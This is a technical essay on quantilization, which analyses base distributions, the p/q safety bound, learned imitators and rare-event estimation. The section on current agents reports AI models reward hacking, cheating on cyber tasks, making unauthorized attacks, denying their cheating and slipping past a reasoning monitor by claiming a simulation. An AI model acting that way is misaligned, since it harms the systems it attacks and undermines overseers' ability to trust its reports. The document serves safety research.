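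How far a base can be trusted also depends on the proxy. If the fund's designers subtracted the damage to other investors from profit, the proxy would include the harm from a panic, and the same traders would make a safer base. Trust also depends on who is acting, because the relevant loss is the one that follows when the agent takes the action. A trader who repeats a rumour to a colleague does little harm, but an agent that repeats it to a million subscribers might start a crash.

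In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn sets a higher standard by requiring that designers be able to sample from the base many times without ever getting a bad output. Jermyn admits that nobody knows how to write down such a distribution explicitly. The limit p/q is slightly less strict. To keep the chance of a dangerous action below 1 in 1,000 at q = 0.01, p has to be below 1 in 100,000.

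Some assumption about the proxy's errors is unavoidable. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that learn from a reward signal that may be wrong in some states. They measure an agent's regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of what an agent with full knowledge would earn. They prove that if every pattern of error is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. In one of their examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. Without further information, the robot can't tell whether the false reward comes from the shower or from baking cakes. A trusted base distribution is one way to supply that information.

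### Uniform over states or actions

The simplest base distribution gives every option the same probability, and designers can specify it without collecting data about people. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches a threshold δ, and stays there.

Let s be the largest share of states that could be corrupt, meaning that their observed reward differs from their true reward. The analysis also assumes that the agent can reach any state and remain in it, and that high rewards are common. Specifically, for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least 1 − δ of the states then qualify (apart from corrupt ones that show too low a reward, which only help), so the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most s/(1 − δ). Any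 other state the agent picks is worth at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

δ × (1 − s/(1 − δ))

This is highest at δ = 1 − √s, where the regret is at most 1 − (1 − √s)². The chance of picking a corrupt state is p/q, with p = s and q = √s.

| Share of corrupt states | Threshold | Chance of picking a corrupt state, at most | Regret per step, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
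| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 32% | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 |

Under similar conditions, a conventional agent and one that used Bayesian reasoning to correct for corruption both had a worst-case regret close to 1. Randomizing is a large improvement if corrupt states are rare, but its regret bound is roughly 2√s for small s, so making corruption a hundred times rarer lowers the bound only by a factor of ten.

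Everitt and colleagues say that the ability to stay in any state is typically missing outside toy problems. For a uniform base, the more serious difficulty is the assumption that good options are common. If one random sequence of motor signals in a trillion makes coffee, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a trillion to do so reliably. Its expected loss is then capped at a trillion times the base's.

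Designers who choose a uniform base distribution also have to decide what it is uniform over. Suppose an agent has 100 actions. One leads to an honest state worth 0.9, and the other 99 lead to a single corrupt state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. Everitt and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that two common methods of randomizing an agent's actions would leave it in the corrupt state nearly all the time. Their quantilizer chooses randomly between the two states and ends up in the honest one half the time. But a quantilizer with a uniform base over the 100 actions would do no better than those two methods. Its base already leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, and at any q up to 0.99 the quantilizer would go there every time.

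### Many variants of one dangerous plan

The last example bears on a general objection to quantilizers, which is that a dangerous plan can have many variants, and these might take up all the places near the top of the ranking. For example, an agent could break into the exchange on any of a thousand nights, by any of a thousand routes.

The number of variants does not matter, because q measures probability under γ. If the traders in the base attempt a break-in once in a million decisions, all the variants together have a probability of one in a million, however many there are, and the limit p/q applies to that total.

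The objection succeeds against a base that is uniform over a list of plans, because each variant added to the list gets an equal share of the probability. If the list has 1,000 honest plans and one harmful plan, p is about 0.001. Adding 999 rewordings of the harmful plan raises p to 0.5, even though nothing in the world has changed.

### Uniform over outcomes

A base distribution that is uniform over outcomes avoids counting the same result many times, but it introduces another problem. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result about agents that choose among outcomes or lotteries over outcomes. Let B be a set of outcomes that contains n copies of a smaller set A, and take any utility function and all the versions of it made by permuting utilities among outcomes. A quantilizer with a uniform base favours B in at least n times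 as many of these versions as it favours A. The same holds for maximisers, satisficers and best-of-n.

Their simplest example is the game Pac-Man, in which the player dies at once, survives to eat a cherry, or survives to eat an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. At q = 1/3, the quantilizer takes the best outcome, so it survives under four of the six assignments. At q = 2/3, it picks one of the best two at random, so it survives for certain under two assignments and half the time under the other four. At q = 1, it survives two-thirds of the time whatever the utilities are.

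The average over the six assignments is two-thirds in every case, so quantilizing does not weaken the tendency. The tendency is already in the base, because two of its three outcomes require survival. If most of the outcomes that a capable agent could bring about required it to keep running or gather resources, an agent that merely imitated a uniform base over outcomes would usually do so. If the designers counted such behaviour as dangerous, p would be close to 1 and the limit p/q would be useless.

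Turner and Tadepalli's result counts permuted utility functions, most of which are goals nobody would write down, so it does not show that a quantilizer will seek power with the proxy its designers actually choose. "Power" here means access to many further outcomes, which may be harmless. The part about quantilizers also covers only a uniform base over outcomes or lotteries. As Turner and Tadepalli point out, turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Driving to the destination takes great competence, which a uniform base over outcomes assumes.

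### Weighting plans by the length of their description

Designers could also choose a γ that favours simple plans. Suppose a plan is sampled from γ by running random bits as a program and taking the plan it prints. A plan whose shortest program is n bits long then has a probability of roughly 2^−n, so each extra bit roughly halves the probability.

One criticism is that a quantilizer over this base behaves almost like a maximiser whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits, and vice versa.

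The best plan that fits in n bits has a base probability of about 2^−n. At q = 2^−n, the top fraction q therefore contains only that plan and others that score at least as well, so the quantilizer does at least as well as a maximiser limited to n bits of output. Conversely, a short program can generate a pseudo-random list of plans in the proportions given by γ. About one entry in 2^n lies in the top fraction q, so one will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of 2^n entries. Stating its position takes only slightly more than n bits, so a maximiser with that much output can name that plan or a better one.

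When q is one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits plus a constant. The critics conclude that if limiting a powerful system's output is an inadequate safeguard, so is quantilization. Their worry is reasonable for this base, because harmful plans can have short descriptions, such as "Find a maximiser that somebody has already written, and run it."

But the argument shows only that the method depends on its base distribution. In the fund example, the break-in has a base probability of zero, so a quantilizer can't select it at any value of q, however short its program is. In the coffee robot example, if people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, and the proxy scores successes above failures, a 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts always succeeds. It adds log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits of selection, as the critics would predict, but it selects from human attempts rather than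 from all programs.

### Recorded human actions

Records of human behavior are an attractive base distribution because people seldom cause catastrophes in ordinary work. The forum post *When to use quantilization* gives another reason to expect a low hidden loss: the stated reward should account for mistakes that teachers often make themselves. If traders regularly caused crashes, someone writing a proxy for trading would probably remember to penalize crashes. This reasoning is weakest for harm that everyone in a profession causes but nobody counts, because that harm is common in the records and missing from the proxy.

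A record is also finite. With 10,000 recorded decisions, a 0.001-quantilizer chooses among ten of them, and below q = 0.0001 it always repeats the highest-scoring one.

A record also contains little variety for any one situation. Skilled people often do nearly the same thing each time, and the exceptions may be slips and experiments. Suppose an operator takes the standard action 95% of the time, and everything in the other 5% scores higher on the proxy. A 0.1-quantilizer would then draw half its actions from the slips and experiments. This is within the guarantee, but the average quality of the operator's work would be a poor guide to the agent's actions.

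The most serious limitation is that a record covers only situations that have already occurred. In a new situation, an agent needs a model to estimate what people would do.

### A learned imitator

A model trained to predict human behaviour, such as a language model trained on human text, can supply a base distribution for situations that nobody has recorded. However, training does little to prevent the kind of error that matters more for safety. It heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people do, but hardly penalizes it for giving a small probability to something they never do.

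Suppose people never take a certain dangerous action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the imitator spreads the remaining probability correctly, its average log probability is only about 0.0001 lower than a perfect imitator's, a difference no ordinary test would detect. Yet a 0.001-quantilizer over the imitator might take the action one time in ten. In general, if the imitator makes some actions m times as likely as people do, a q-quantilizer over the imitator can make them m/q times as likely as people do, and m is infinite for an action that people never take.

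*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem can persist no matter how much data the imitator has. The proof is about an idealized Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of every program that could have produced the human actions so far, giving shorter programs more weight.

Suppose one program copies the humans in all circumstances, while another copies them until some simple, unprecedented event occurs and from then on pursues nearly the highest reward it can get. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two programs. The second is longer by the code needed to specify the event, the goal and a search for a good policy. If that code takes Δ extra bits, the second program keeps at least 2^−Δ of the weight of the first.

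An agent that maximizes reward under a penalty for KL divergence from this imitator can therefore wait for the event and then adopt the second program's behaviour, with a KL divergence of about Δ bits. More human data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex. Cohen and colleagues show that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

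The theorem concerns KL penalties, so its implications for a quantilizer must be calculated separately. The limit p/q still applies, where p is the weight that the imitator gives to such behaviour. Code for a search might well need hundreds of bits, which would make a weight of 2^−Δ negligible at any practical q. But 2^−Δ is a lower bound, and the theorem gives no upper bound on the total weight of behaviour that no human would show. In new situations, this imitator relies partly on its initial preference for short programs, so the criticism of bases weighted by description length also applies to it.

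Cohen and colleagues also tested whether an agent can behave in simple, unhuman ways while staying close to a real model. They used Mixtral, an openly available language model, as both the imitator and the student in a simulated conversation. The agent played the teacher and was rewarded according to how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over each conversation of 256 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A nat is a unit of log probability, and 10 nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000 in probability.

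With 20 nats, the agent learned to stay silent. The student then gave empty replies too, which the reward model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The agent used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts and preferred the untuned Mixtral to the 10-nat agent in 85% of cases and to the 20-nat agent in 89%.

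The researchers did not measure how often real teachers repeatedly meet a student's remarks with silence, but they think it implausible that this happens in even one in 22,000 conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats from the people the imitator was copying. The evidence comes from a handful of training runs on one model. The result matters for quantilizers because a quantilizer with q of about 1 in 22,000 also departs from its base by 10 nats. The experiment did not test the smaller departure of 4.6 nats that corresponds to q = 0.01.

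As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models that are plausible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. If three plausible models assign a break-in probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

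If the set includes the correct model of the people, this imitator is no more likely to take any action than they are. A large enough set includes the correct model with high probability. A quantilizer that used this imitator as its base distribution, and treated asking for help as an action, would then be at most 1/q times as likely to take any other action as the real people are.

The exact method cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a step toward an approximation, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers all the relevant possibilities. The agent would also need people available to answer its questions, though in theory the questions become rarer over time.

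### Prompts and further training

A designer who uses a language model as the base distribution also has to choose a prompt. Jermyn suggests telling the model that it is a good person who wants to accomplish the task and letting it describe how. The model may still produce the plan of someone who only believes they are good. The designer could ask for a good and extremely capable person to get better plans, but this raises the odds of a bad outcome. The model might, for example, play a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

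Carey remarks that a prompted language model can itself be regarded as a quantilizer, with q equal to the likelihood that a human would write the prompt. The reason is a property of conditional probability. If P describes human text, x is the prompt and a is the continuation, then

P(a given x) = P(x and a)/P(x) ≤ P(a)/P(x)

If one human text in a million begins with a given prompt, conditioning on that prompt can make a continuation up to a million times as likely as it is in human text overall. Selecting from the top 1% of the model's answers raises the maximum factor to 100 million. A designer who counted only the selection would put the maximum at 100.

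An unusual prompt can lead to harmful answers in the worst case, but a request for a particular soup recipe may be just as rare, and its answers are harmless. The danger is that designers may trust the prompted model's outputs as they trust ordinary human text, even when the two have little in common. They can avoid this by treating the prompted model as the base distribution and estimating its hidden loss directly, with the same prompt that the agent will use.

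Reinforcement learning changes the base again. Developers commonly train a text-predicting model further to earn a high reward, usually with a KL penalty for drifting from the original. The trained model is no longer purely an imitator, because a proxy has already shaped its probabilities. If this training made some output r times as likely, a quantilizer over the trained model can make it r/q times as likely as it was under the original predictor. For example, silence would be an ordinary action in a base built from the silent teacher, and selecting for positive replies would favour it further.

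Such training can also make harmful outputs rarer, in which case the trained model may be the safer base. Either way, designers need to re-estimate k for the trained model, because an estimate for the human data or the original predictor no longer applies.

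## When the base distribution contains dangerous actions

A quantilizer can be dangerous even if its base distribution is very safe on average. The agent samples only from the top fraction of the base, so the risk depends on how much of that fraction is dangerous. That share depends on how often actions drawn from the base succeed honestly, as well as how often they do harm.

### The dangerous share of the top fraction

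Suppose that under γ an honest success has probability s and a dangerous exploit has probability p. Both earn the highest proxy score, and everything else scores lower. Designers who want the agent to succeed every time would set q = s + p, so that only these actions are eligible. The agent then takes the exploit with probability

p/(s + p)

The table gives this share for p = 1 in 10,000.

| Honest success, s | q | Dangerous share of the top fraction |
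|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1001 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0011 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00011 | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 0.000101 | 99% |

The base distribution produces harmful actions equally often in every row, but selecting from it becomes more dangerous as the task gets harder, because legitimate successes become rare while exploits don't. The guarantee still holds in every row. With q = s + p, the dangerous share equals the limit p/q, but in the bottom row that limit is close to 1, so the guarantee gives almost no protection.

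Raising q brings failures into the top fraction, which makes exploits and honest successes rarer by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. In the bottom row, the agent takes a hundred exploits for every honest success at any larger q. Lowering q also leaves the ratio unchanged if tied actions share the probability in proportion to their base probabilities, but worsens it if exploits score slightly higher than honest work. To improve the ratio, designers need a proxy that ranks exploits lower or a base distribution with some of the exploits filtered out.

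By the same formula, p has to be below about s/10,000 to keep the dangerous share below 1 in 10,000. That is 1 in 10 million if the base succeeds at the task once in 1,000 attempts, and 1 in 10 billion if it succeeds once in a million.

Holding p fixed while s falls is a simplification. On some tasks p falls too, because cheating is as hard as doing the task. On others p rises with difficulty, because people or models who fail honestly start looking for shortcuts. In the extreme case, a task has no honest solution, so s is zero and any action that earns the top score is an exploit.

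### How dangerous actions enter a base

A base that copies people also copies the reckless and the dishonest among them, in proportion to their numbers. Suppose the fund's designers changed the proxy from profit to an unbroken record of monthly gains over ten years. Hardly any honest trader achieves this, but a trader can easily fake it by inventing the figures. The top fraction of the base could therefore be mostly fraud, even if the base still consisted of the same mostly honest people. Because undiscovered fraud looks like honest success in the records, designers who trusted them would underestimate p and overestimate s.

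A learned imitator adds its own errors by giving small probabilities to actions no person would take. Whether these errors are small enough depends on the success rate s. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 is minor when s is 1 in 10, but when s is 1 in a million, an error is 100 times as likely as a success.

A language model may also play a character the designers did not ask for. Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a model prompted to write as a good and very capable biologist might play a deceptive AI pretending to be one. As q falls, the quantilizer draws on outputs that are less likely under the base distribution, and Jermyn expects it to encounter something non-human more often.

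The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the model plays a deceptive AI one time in a million and a human expert otherwise, and that the deceptive AI always produces a dangerous plan with a top score. If the human experts reach that score honestly once in 1,000 attempts, 0.1% of the top-scoring plans are dangerous. If they reach it once in 10 million attempts, 91% are. The model plays the deceptive AI equally often in both cases, but when the human experts almost always fail, most of the top-scoring plans come from the deceptive AI. These probabilities are invented, and Jermyn supports the claim by argument rather than with measurements.

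A commenter on the post expects vulnerabilities from an unsafe training distribution to matter more than the statistical trade-off between selection and safety. The two are hard to separate because the training distribution largely determines p, and selection multiplies p.

Reinforcement learning can make exploits common, because a model learns to repeat any exploit that an automatic grader accepts. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew were exploitable. The trained model made unauthorized cyberattacks in all their simulated replications of recent incidents, while the model they started from never made one in their simulations. They regard the experiment as a plausible proxy for a training run without serious efforts to prevent cheating, so it shows that reinforcement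 learning can have this effect but doesn't measure how much it has affected released models.

The trained model still appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader, and the researchers found the problem very hard to detect with ordinary alignment tests. A clean result from such tests would therefore be weak evidence that a base is safe when its outputs will be scored. A quantilizer applies its proxy only after the base has produced its candidates, so designers can avoid mentioning the scoring in the prompt. This may not be enough if the task itself looks like a graded exercise.

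### Rates in current AI agents

In 2026, several organizations published rates of cheating or unauthorized action by AI models. These rates show how often models that might serve as a base do things their operators have ruled out. They are not estimates of p, because most of the acts counted were not catastrophic.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber tasks in which they have to find a hidden string in a simulated system while following rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) counts an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action as cheating if it serves as a shortcut to the goal. All five models in the analysis tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) lists the rates, which are lower bounds because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases.

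On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model it had examined before public release. The test ran in a simulation, without the classifiers designed to block attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test.

Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. In the assessment, it describes a task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. It counted runs in which a model was willing to take a severely harmful action.

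Ordinary work produces much lower rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (2026) reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Event and setting | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
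| Attempted cheating in cyber tasks | GPT-5.4 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.5 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, Claude Mythos Preview 7.8% | The Decoder |
| Completed out-of-scope attack in a simulation, classifiers off | GPT-6 Astra 29.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3%, GPT-5.5 0% | Help Net Security |
| Severely harmful action in a task with no permitted solution | Claude Mythos 5 about 80%, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30% | Anthropic |
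| Flag for more serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol 0.13%, GPT-6 Astra 0.06% | Socket |

Astra's rate is several hundred times higher in AISI's simulation than in OpenAI's, partly because the two organizations counted different things. But a model has no single value of p, because the base distribution also depends on the prompt, tools and task. If the rate from the coding work were p, a 0.01-quantilizer would take such an action at most 6% of the time. If the rate from the attack simulation were p, the limit would be uninformative at any q below 0.29.

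The two tests also rank the models differently. Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol in coding work but completed attacks more than four times as often in AISI's simulation. In the cyber tasks, AISI found no clear trend with capability and attributes much of the variation to how developers trained each model. Designers therefore can't assume that a newer or more capable model makes a safer or more dangerous base. Measurements also go out of date quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6 Astra already has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A base built on the new model would need its own tests.

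Instructions can lower the rate of dangerous actions but don't eliminate them. When AISI rewrote its instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that had no solution, and on 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45%, and on 37.5% with the discouraging prompt. In a similar test of impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the discouraging prompt cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it (31.6%) than without it (24%).

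The highest cheating rates come from tasks with no permitted solution, where s = 0. The most persistent attempt to cheat that AISI describes also occurred on a task that its staff had accidentally made impossible. These tests differ in too many ways to show how quickly cheating rises with difficulty, but they don't support the assumption that p falls when s does.

METR (2026) estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, though it published no percentage. Sol completed tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time if METR counted cheating as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement, but the gap shows how much of the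 model's apparent success on long tasks came from cheating. When METR discarded the attempts to cheat, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, so every run it had for those tasks must have been an attempt to cheat. A quantilizer that used Sol as its base distribution and a task's automatic score as its proxy would have had no honest runs to choose from on those tasks.

Models sometimes notice signs that a test is simulated and may behave differently because of them, which could bias the results in either direction. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so they might be more careful in a real one. But a model could also behave better when it suspects a test. OpenAI cautions in its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

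### Testing a base by sampling

Suppose designers draw n independent actions from γ and find no dangerous ones. If dangerous actions have probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls below 5% once np exceeds 3, so they can conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

To keep p/q below 1 in 10,000 at q = 0.01, p has to be below 1 in a million. Showing this takes about 3 million samples with no dangerous acts, or about 4.7 million if the test allows for one. For the task that the base completes once in a million attempts, where q is also about one in a million, the same standard would take 30 billion samples with no dangerous acts.

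The calculation assumes that the detector catches every dangerous act. If it caught each one with probability d, independently of the others, a clean record would only bound p above by 3/(nd). A detector that caught half of them would therefore need twice as many samples for the same bound. But real detectors tend to miss whole kinds of dangerous act, and taking more samples doesn't correct for that.

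When Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents it was investigating, it found that one type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Asking models about their own conduct also works poorly. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often did not mention the attempt. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

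The samples also have to come from the situations in which the agent will work. Anthropic's initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents, and it later searched roughly 481 million. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The larger search found nothing as severe beyond the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, or about one in 70 million. Yet when Anthropic recreated the situation behind one of the incidents, the same model was willing to do severe harm about 80% of the time. The overall rate was low mostly because the models were seldom in such a situation.

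The limit p/q applies to each situation separately, using that situation's p. Suppose an agent meets a treacherous situation once in 1,000 decisions, and its base distribution chooses a harmful action there 80% of the time. Over all decisions, the base distribution chooses a harmful action about once in 1,250. Using this average as p would give a limit of 8% on the chance that a 0.01-quantilizer does harm in any one decision, but in the treacherous situation it could do harm every time.

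Designers can reduce inspection by checking only what the quantilizer would select. They could generate 3 million samples, rank them by proxy score and inspect the top 1%. If all 30,000 of these were clean, the dangerous share of the top fraction would be at most about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the same protection as finding all 3 million clean. This result would hold only for that proxy and that q, whereas a limit on p covers every proxy. Selection may also make inspection harder, because a proxy that rewards plans that look good will select the dangerous plans that look best.

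### Estimating events too rare to sample

Running an agent three million times is often impractical, though generating three million short answers may be feasible. In Anthropic's incidents, each run took about 10 to 34 hours, and three million 10-hour runs would take more than 3,000 years of running time. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the probability of an event that never occurs in the sample.

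*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate how likely a rare output is. In importance sampling, researchers draw inputs from an altered distribution that makes the output more common, then weight each input to correct for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the altered distribution as under the original, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of an occurrence. In activation extrapolation, they fit a probability distribution to the model's activations and calculate how much of its probability lies in the region that would produce the output. One version splits each observed activation vector into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Every first part can then be paired with every second part, so n observed vectors yield n² synthetic ones.

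The methods were tested on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The task was to estimate the probability that a particular token would be the model's top prediction for a random input. The chosen tokens had true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling and extrapolation both did better than plain sampling, which nearly always gives an estimate of zero at such low rates, and importance sampling did best.

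Importance sampling still has to find at least one input that triggers the event. Otherwise it estimates the probability as zero, which is the most dangerous mistake in a safety test. Wu and Hilton handled zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities when testing a real system. They propose an accuracy measure that gives zero estimates a large but finite penalty and lets users choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

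They also propose a new estimation method, which breaks the rare event into a series of more likely steps. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion can be the last of nine steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10 given the one before. The method starts from typical internal states, keeps those closest to producing the event, generates new states near them and repeats. It was usually more accurate than the best earlier extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. That would be a good reason to prefer the earlier method when checking a base distribution for catastrophic actions. These experiments again used single tokens and models of one to four layers, so neither study shows that its methods would work for an agent's plans.

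A third method works with full-sized models but covers a smaller range. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a query the model usually refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They measure this chance for each query in a test set, then use the ten riskiest queries to forecast the risk of the worst query in a much larger set.

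The forecast relies on the logarithm of the highest probability of harm shrinking by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing harm, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives about 2.7 for the riskiest 0.01%, or a chance of about 1 in 500, and doing so once more gives about 1.8 for the riskiest 0.001%, or about 1 in 60. A quantilizer's designers need this kind of forecast because the limit p/q is weakest in the situation with the highest p.

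Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

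If a quantilizer's designers underestimate p by a factor of ten, their calculated limit on dangerous actions is ten times too low. To get a true limit of 1 in 10,000, they could aim for a forecast of 1 in 100,000, which leaves room for an error of that size, but many errors were larger. To cover millions of situations, they would also have to extrapolate much further than Jones and colleagues did.

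Jones and colleagues avoided some of the sampling by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer directly, which takes a single run of the model. Designers can do the same with a base distribution if they can write down the dangerous output. This gives only a lower bound on p, since a dangerous plan can be worded in many ways and there may be other dangerous plans nobody has written down.

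The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the riskiest ones continue to follow the same pattern. A regime change would break the second assumption, just as it breaks the relationship between proxy and goal in extremal Goodhart. If a model does harm only when a task is impossible, and every test task has a solution, the forecast will not reflect that danger. A low forecast therefore applies only to situations like those in the test, though a high one is still a good reason to reject a base distribution.

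## Setting q and paying for a safer base

Once designers have estimated the base's expected hidden loss k, or its rate of dangerous actions p, they can decide how strictly to select. Lowering q raises the average proxy score of the agent's actions but raises the cap on hidden loss much faster.

Suppose the proxy scores of actions drawn from γ are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations above the base's mean. The top fraction q then has an average score of φ(z)/q, where z is the score that a fraction q of actions exceed and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The last two columns are for a base with k = 0.01 standard deviations. The floor is the average proxy score minus k/q.

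| q | Average proxy score | Cap as a multiple of k | Cap on hidden loss | Floor under true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | 40 | 0.4 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 | 10 | −6.63 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | −9,995 |

The first tenfold reduction in q raises the average score by 1.75 standard deviations. The next two raise it by 0.91 and 0.70, and each reduction multiplies the cap by ten. Reducing q from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises the average score by less than 50% but multiplies the cap by a thousand.

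How much proxy score is gained by lowering q depends on the shape of the upper tail of the base's scores. If the tail fell exponentially, every tenfold reduction in q would raise the average score by 2.3 standard deviations. If the proxy only recorded pass or fail, and half the base's actions passed, lowering q below 0.5 would gain nothing. Designers can measure the gain by scoring a sample of base actions, because it doesn't depend on true utility.

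Jeremy Gillen's forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests, as a rough intuition, that a 0.001-quantilizer with a base of human actions is about as intelligent as a one-in-a-thousand person. Gillen warns against trusting this intuition too much, but by that measure, a quantilizer with q at one in a million would match someone among the 8,000 or so most capable people alive.

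### Choosing q

Demski and Garrabrant set q by dividing k by the largest expected loss that the designers would accept. With k = 0.01 and an acceptable loss of 0.2, q is 0.05. Gillen objects that designers don't know how much loss is too much. Designers can avoid that question by choosing the q with the highest floor, though they still need a value for k.

The floor is the total score of the eligible actions, weighted by their base probabilities, minus k, all divided by q. In effect, k is a fixed charge that the eligible actions share. Letting in slightly lower-scoring actions spreads the charge more widely but also dilutes the average score. It raises the floor if those actions score above the current floor, and lowers it if they score below. The floor is therefore highest when it equals the cut-off score. For normally distributed scores, this happens when

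φ(z) − zq = k

The left-hand side is the average amount by which base scores exceed the cut-off, where scores below the cut-off contribute zero. With k = 0.01, the cut-off is 1.94 and q is about 0.026. The same rule applies to the fund example, where a 0.05-quantilizer had a floor of 7.22. Share-picking scores 7, so admitting it would have lowered the floor.

A tenfold change in k changes the best q by a factor of seven or eight. At k = 0.1, the best q is about 0.18 and the floor is 0.90. At k = 0.001, the best q is about 0.0033 and the floor is about 2.72. The best q never reaches zero if k is positive and the base's average score is finite, because as q shrinks, k/q eventually grows faster than the average score of the top fraction. If every action has the same proxy score, selection gains nothing, so imitation has the best floor.

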